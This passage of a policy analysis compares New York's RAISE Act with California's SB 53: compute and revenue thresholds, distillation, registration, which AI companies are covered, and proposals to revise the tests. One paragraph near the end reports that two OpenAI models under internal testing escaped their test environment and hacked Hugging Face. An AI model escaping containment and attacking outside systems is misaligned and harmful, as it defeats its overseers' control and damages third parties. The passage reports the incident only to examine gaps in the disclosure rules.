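The difference is greatest if the lab never releases the model. The December text defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, except to train, develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. A company that used an unreleased model internally for other purposes would have had to publish a safety protocol. In the new text, "deploy" means making the model available to someone else. The framework that large frontier developers must publish still covers internal use, but a smaller developer that keeps its model to itself doesn't have to publish anything. Such a case is plausible, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*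 gave Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as an example of a lab that has no revenue and is thought to be doing large training runs.

Suppose a firm's only training project is to distill another company's frontier model for $6 million. Under the December text, the new model was a frontier model because it cost more than $5 million, but the firm had no duties because its spending fell short of the $100 million threshold for a large developer. Under the new text, the model is not a frontier model. At the price per operation that the lab paid, $6 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the compute threshold. The teacher's compute presumably stays out of the total, at least if the student is a new model, because the counting rule adds only the compute for the developer's changes to "a preceding foundation model".

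So the distillation clause would not have affected a small independent distiller, but it would have applied if the lab in the first example had distilled its own model for $6 million. As a large developer, the lab would have needed a safety protocol for the small model too, and could not have released it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new text does not cover the small model. The distillation clause would have covered some small, capable models of the sort Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about when they wrote about o1-mini, if the developer had made them by distillation.

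According to Lapowsky, the clause was there to keep companies like DeepSeek within the law. One of her anonymous sources said of its removal, "They just let China off the hook," which overstates what the clause could do. The law would still have covered a Chinese company only if its compute costs for frontier models exceeded $100 million. Distillation can also cost far less than $5 million. Appenzeller and Perault put the final run of one DeepSeek model, distilled into Meta's Llama, at under $1,000.

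### How close the December text came to a spending trigger

The December text was closer than the current law to the $1 billion spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan had sketched. It measured spending on AI development, so it could cover a lab whether its money came from investors or customers. The dollar amounts may also have been close. If the final training run accounts for only a tenth of a model's cost, as Appenzeller and Perault think it may, $100 million in compute cost corresponds to about $1 billion in total development cost. The current law's revenue test counts income from cloud services, advertising and groceries, so it is a poor measure of how much AI research a company does.

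It was still not an entity-based trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sense, because it counted only spending on frontier models. If the lab with $400 million had divided the money among five models at $80 million each, none would have been a frontier model, and the lab's total would have been zero. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have counted the company's whole research budget for the year. The December total also never reset, so a company that had once passed $100 million would have remained a large developer even if it stopped training models.

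### The argument over matching California

Hochul defended the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in a statement that Government Technology quotes. The trade group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed it for reducing the patchwork of state rules and giving companies that operate across state lines clearer expectations. A developer can now work out its status once, with one count of operations and one revenue figure, and get the same answer in both states. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that one state might cover a model that another does not.

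Uniformity is a reason to use the same test as California, whatever that test is. Appenzeller and Perault argue for revenue in particular, because it is easier to calculate than spending and a company with plenty of it can pay for lawyers and auditors. They point out that several companies often contribute to one model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million, it is hard to say how much the first developer spent on the model. They think distillation makes this worse, because a full account of a student model's cost would include the teacher model's and could push a startup over the threshold.

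Their point about shared models is good, and the December text did not clearly address it. But the text did deal with distillation, since it counted only the compute cost of the student model. Revenue is also a poor guide to whether a lab can afford to comply when investors have given it $400 million for a single training run. Appenzeller and Perault reply that startups raise such sums because they need them to compete, and that treating them like big technology companies would put them further behind. That argument supports more lenient treatment of startups, but it has no bearing on how dangerous their models are.

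The sponsors had wanted a threshold based on compute cost because, as City & State explains, many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital but have little or no revenue, and Chinese companies generally have lower revenues too. Lapowsky points out that the large developers already had these duties in California, so repeating them in New York would mainly give a second attorney general the power to punish violations. Her sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's during negotiations, which suggests that the industry did not need the two laws to match completely.

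Bores and Gounardes nevertheless called the deal a victory, and Bores said it had moved the bill "beyond SB 53". He was right about the duties, since New York has a shorter reporting deadline and a new office with more authority. But New York set the same threshold as California for which developers have the full duties.

### Section 1428 and the start of registration

New York's law, unlike California's, requires large frontier developers to register. Under section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The section sets out no grounds for refusing a company, so it creates a register rather than a licensing system.

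The statement describes the company, not the capabilities of its models. It gives the names the company does business under, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did at some point in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners.

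The ownership list could help the state decide when an investor controls a lab closely enough to be its affiliate, which both laws leave open. But only large frontier developers have to file the list, so a lab with little revenue that has decided its biggest investor is not an affiliate will not register, and the state will not see who owns it. The Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, may be able to address this by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules under the act as broad and notes that California's agency has no equivalent. The $500 million and 10^26 thresholds are in the statute, so changing them would presumably require new legislation.

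The department divides the cost of running the system among the registered companies "in pro rata shares", but the section does not specify whether these are equal or based on size. A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any assessment it owes. Over a full year, the penalty would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for this class of company. The department must also publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed, which may be a stronger incentive because anyone can notice who is missing.

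Hochul announced in September 2026 that the state would start directing large developers to register in November, as *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports. The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) had opened registration by mid-November, when Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies have until January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, to register. Because the revenue test on that day uses 2026 revenue, a company with revenue close to $500 million has to decide before closing its books for the year whether to register.

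## Which companies the two tests reach and miss, 2026

Whether a company is a large frontier developer depends on its revenue last year and how much compute it used on its biggest model. AI companies rarely publish the compute figure, and the transparency reports that SB 53 requires don't have to include it. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that these estimates can be off by a factor of up to 30. A model estimated at 10^26 operations could therefore have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. About half the models have no estimate, including nearly every leading model of the past year.

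Some developers have clearly passed the threshold. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 in its data, and puts the later Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Yet Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that "no current foundation models meet this threshold", while estimating that the law covers five to eight companies. These claims conflict, because a company without a model above 10^26 is not a frontier developer. The error may go back to 2024, when Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported that no known model had passed 10^26 and predicted the first would come in 2024 or 2025. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models that the two tests captured in 2025, and names OpenAI and xAI as developers.

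### Companies in the upper tier

xAI has the best-documented compute. On revenue, it has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so SpaceX's income from launches and satellite internet counts too. If xAI is a separate subsidiary, this follows from the affiliate rule. If the two are now one legal person, SpaceX is itself the developer. The 2026 test uses revenue from 2025, before the merger, and the definition doesn't specify when two companies must be affiliates. The question makes little difference here, because Elon Musk controlled both companies in 2025 and companies under common control are affiliates.

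Google and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising, so only the compute test could exclude them. Given their computing resources and their competition with xAI, both have very likely passed 10^26 operations. OpenAI earns billions and has almost certainly passed that threshold too. Brookings also lists Microsoft, but Microsoft qualifies only if it has trained a model above the threshold itself, because owning a stake in OpenAI doesn't make OpenAI's compute count as Microsoft's.

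Anthropic also earns billions, but it less clearly meets the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but calls the estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it comparable with the total that SB 53 uses.

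"Most" allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10^26. McCandlish also expected a lower threshold to bring *more* Claude models under regulation, which implies that some are already regulated. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are not frontier models in the legal sense, so SB 53 doesn't require a safety framework, transparency reports or incident reports for them. Anthropic may apply the same procedures to these models voluntarily. The company-wide duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, still apply.

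### Rich labs without sales, and Chinese developers

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, is the most likely example of a well-funded developer that the revenue test keeps out of the upper tier. If it has started training a model above 10^26 operations, it has only the lighter duties, and otherwise it has none. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. A new lab that spent that much of its investors' money today could afford to train a model above the threshold and would still be in the lower tier.

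The compute test seems to exclude many Chinese developers regardless of their revenue. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earns far more than $500 million a year, but Epoch AI puts its Doubao-pro model at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Unless ByteDance has trained a model with much more compute, it has no duties under either law. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, also passes the revenue test through its other businesses, so its status depends on compute alone.

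Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls China's AI ecosystem "heavily open-weight". Open weights make the compute test somewhat easier to check, because they show how many parameters a model has, and an outsider who also knows the size of the training dataset can estimate the number of training operations. They don't make the revenue test easier to check. DeepSeek is privately owned, and a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them. DeepSeek is also known for training capable models cheaply, so it could fall below either threshold.

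| Company | Model above 10^26? | Over $500 million in revenue? | Likely status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, by published estimates | Yes, with SpaceX | Large frontier developer |
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Some, but not most of its 2026 models | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Google, Meta | Very likely, but undisclosed | Yes | Large frontier developer |
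| Microsoft | Unknown for its own models | Yes | Depends on compute |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | No | Frontier developer at most |
| ByteDance | Not Doubao-pro | Yes | Outside both laws, on that estimate |
| DeepSeek | No sign of one | Undisclosed | Probably outside both laws |

### The argument over revenue

Opponents of the revenue test disagree about what should replace it. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted coverage to depend on the model's risk, regardless of the developer's size. Bommasani and colleagues also advised against using ordinary measures of company size to identify risky developers. The RAISE Act's sponsors wanted to measure a company by its spending on compute, so that the law would cover a lab funded by venture capital rather than revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal includes an alternative threshold of $1 billion in spending, which could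 cover a lab before it sells anything, but not one that spends $433 million.

The year's delay matters more in AI than in slower-growing industries because a lab can become several times larger before its status changes. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year.

Brookings also reports a concern that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", which gives companies a reason to stay just below the 10^26 compute threshold or to arrange their operations to avoid the revenue threshold. The affiliate rule makes it hard to hide revenue in a sister company. Staying below the compute threshold is easier, and outsiders would struggle to detect a developer that undercounted its compute.

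Appenzeller and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz favor a revenue test because revenue is easy to calculate and the test spares startups. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation supports using the two tests together because it thinks they give the law a clear and narrow scope for now. The United States Studies Centre also expects the thresholds not to hinder smaller developers and startups. Revenue is easier to establish than compute because every company keeps accounts, and listed companies publish audited ones. But a private lab can keep its revenue from the public, so outsiders may be unable to check either its revenue or its compute.

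The revenue test will also matter more if cheaper compute lets small firms pass 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. However, a few big companies could release most of those models. The projection also extrapolates a growth trend that most of Anthropic's 2026 models do not seem to have followed.

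The $500 million revenue test has exempted few startups so far, and there is no confirmed case of it exempting a dangerous developer. Every developer known to have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model also has revenue far above $500 million. Safe Superintelligence is a possible exception, but only because outsiders don't know what it has trained.

### Whether 10^26 should stay the gate

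The compute test excludes capable models today. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. Maldonado expects it to cover harmless models as large training runs become ordinary, and to miss dangerous ones that developers make by distilling or compressing a larger model. Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point in 2025 but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic's recommendation deserves some credence because it would cover more of the company's own models.

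Arguments for the 10^26 threshold mostly support having some numerical threshold rather than that particular one. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), support thresholds because they help keep a law narrow, but warn that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete. The Reason Foundation has the same reservation, and cites a rule of thumb that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, a little over three years ago. At that pace, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from that time with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The rule of thumb is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic's 10^25 is closer to the original intention than the figure in the statutes.

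In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering SB 53's disclosure rules. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. OpenAI proposed a different remedy. In August it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The two remedies address different gaps. A model that takes less than 10^26 operations to train isn't a frontier model at any stage, so OpenAI's amendment would miss it. If the model takes more, lowering the threshold wouldn't help, but a broader reporting duty would.

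Maldonado would replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on whether a model has the abilities that create the risks in question. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. This would cover small but dangerous models directly. But a developer can't test for these abilities before training a model, and might avoid looking for them afterwards, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared.

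Measuring capability is also less settled than counting operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores from Anthropic's internal index, on which OpenAI's o3 gets 149 points and GPT-4.5 gets 137, even though GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining. This supports Maldonado's view that the scale of training is a poor guide. But the scores come from different test configurations, and a company near a legal cutoff would have good reason to dispute them.

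The EU combines the two approaches. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer knows before training that the model will probably be covered, and a harmless model can still be exempted. The European Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

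A revenue test makes a lower compute threshold easier to accept, because a startup that passed 10^25 would have only the lighter duties.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 has a procedure for reconsidering both thresholds. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones.

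The last aim, stated in the statute itself, supports some criticism of the revenue test. A lab with billions from investors is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so a definition that excludes it misses its stated purpose. The aim gives less support to critics who object that revenue doesn't measure danger, since the statute doesn't require this definition to measure it.

The department has to take five things into account:

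- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

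These criteria favor numerical thresholds over judgments of capability. A compute threshold gives early notice, and a revenue threshold is simple. Outsiders cannot easily verify either one, but the department could help by recommending that developers disclose their training compute. The duty to follow federal definitions could also make the present test harder to change, because a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same test, according to Maldonado.

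The California Department of Technology collected public input through an online form and promised to review only submissions received before June 1, 2026. Anthropic announced its 10^25 proposal in June and disclosed its training compute in December. The department can still consider both because the law requires it to assess recent evidence. Its first report to the Legislature is due by January 1, 2027. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the entry in California's register of agency reports, lists that due date but no filing date.

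Even if the department recommended major changes in its report, only the Legislature could amend the definitions. The Reason Foundation doubts that the department will be able to persuade legislators year after year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is less worried about California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It objects to copying the arrangement in a federal law, which Congress might take years to update, and wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which models and developers are covered.

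### Proposals of November 2026, and Illinois

Two publications in November 2026 reopened the question of coverage in California. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. If so, the main drawback of a narrow definition is that the state learns little about labs in the lower tier and nothing about labs outside the law. Dean Ball, co-author of the entity-based proposal, was on the report's advisory group and has since joined OpenAI.

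On November 18, Governor Newsom went further and announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The listed proposals include no compute or revenue threshold. Some threshold would presumably survive, because the announcement describes the independent oversight as being for "powerful AI models", but "all" taken literally would remove both tests and cover even a two-person startup. The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), about when the Department of Technology's report is due.

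AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and Maldonado finds that this law, SB 315, matches California's definition. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation. It instead applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, if one model cost them at least $5 million. It would cover a lab like Safe Superintelligence because of its spending, regardless of its sales.

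Commentators describe these laws differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes them in an emerging consensus on "regulating frontier AI models", and Maldonado also treats them as laws about models. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a framework for the largest developers of the most advanced models, a description that covers both tests. None of the three classifies the laws as entity-based, model-based or hybrid. Ball and Ramakrishnan came closest when they sketched a hybrid trigger, but they did so before SB 53 had a revenue test.
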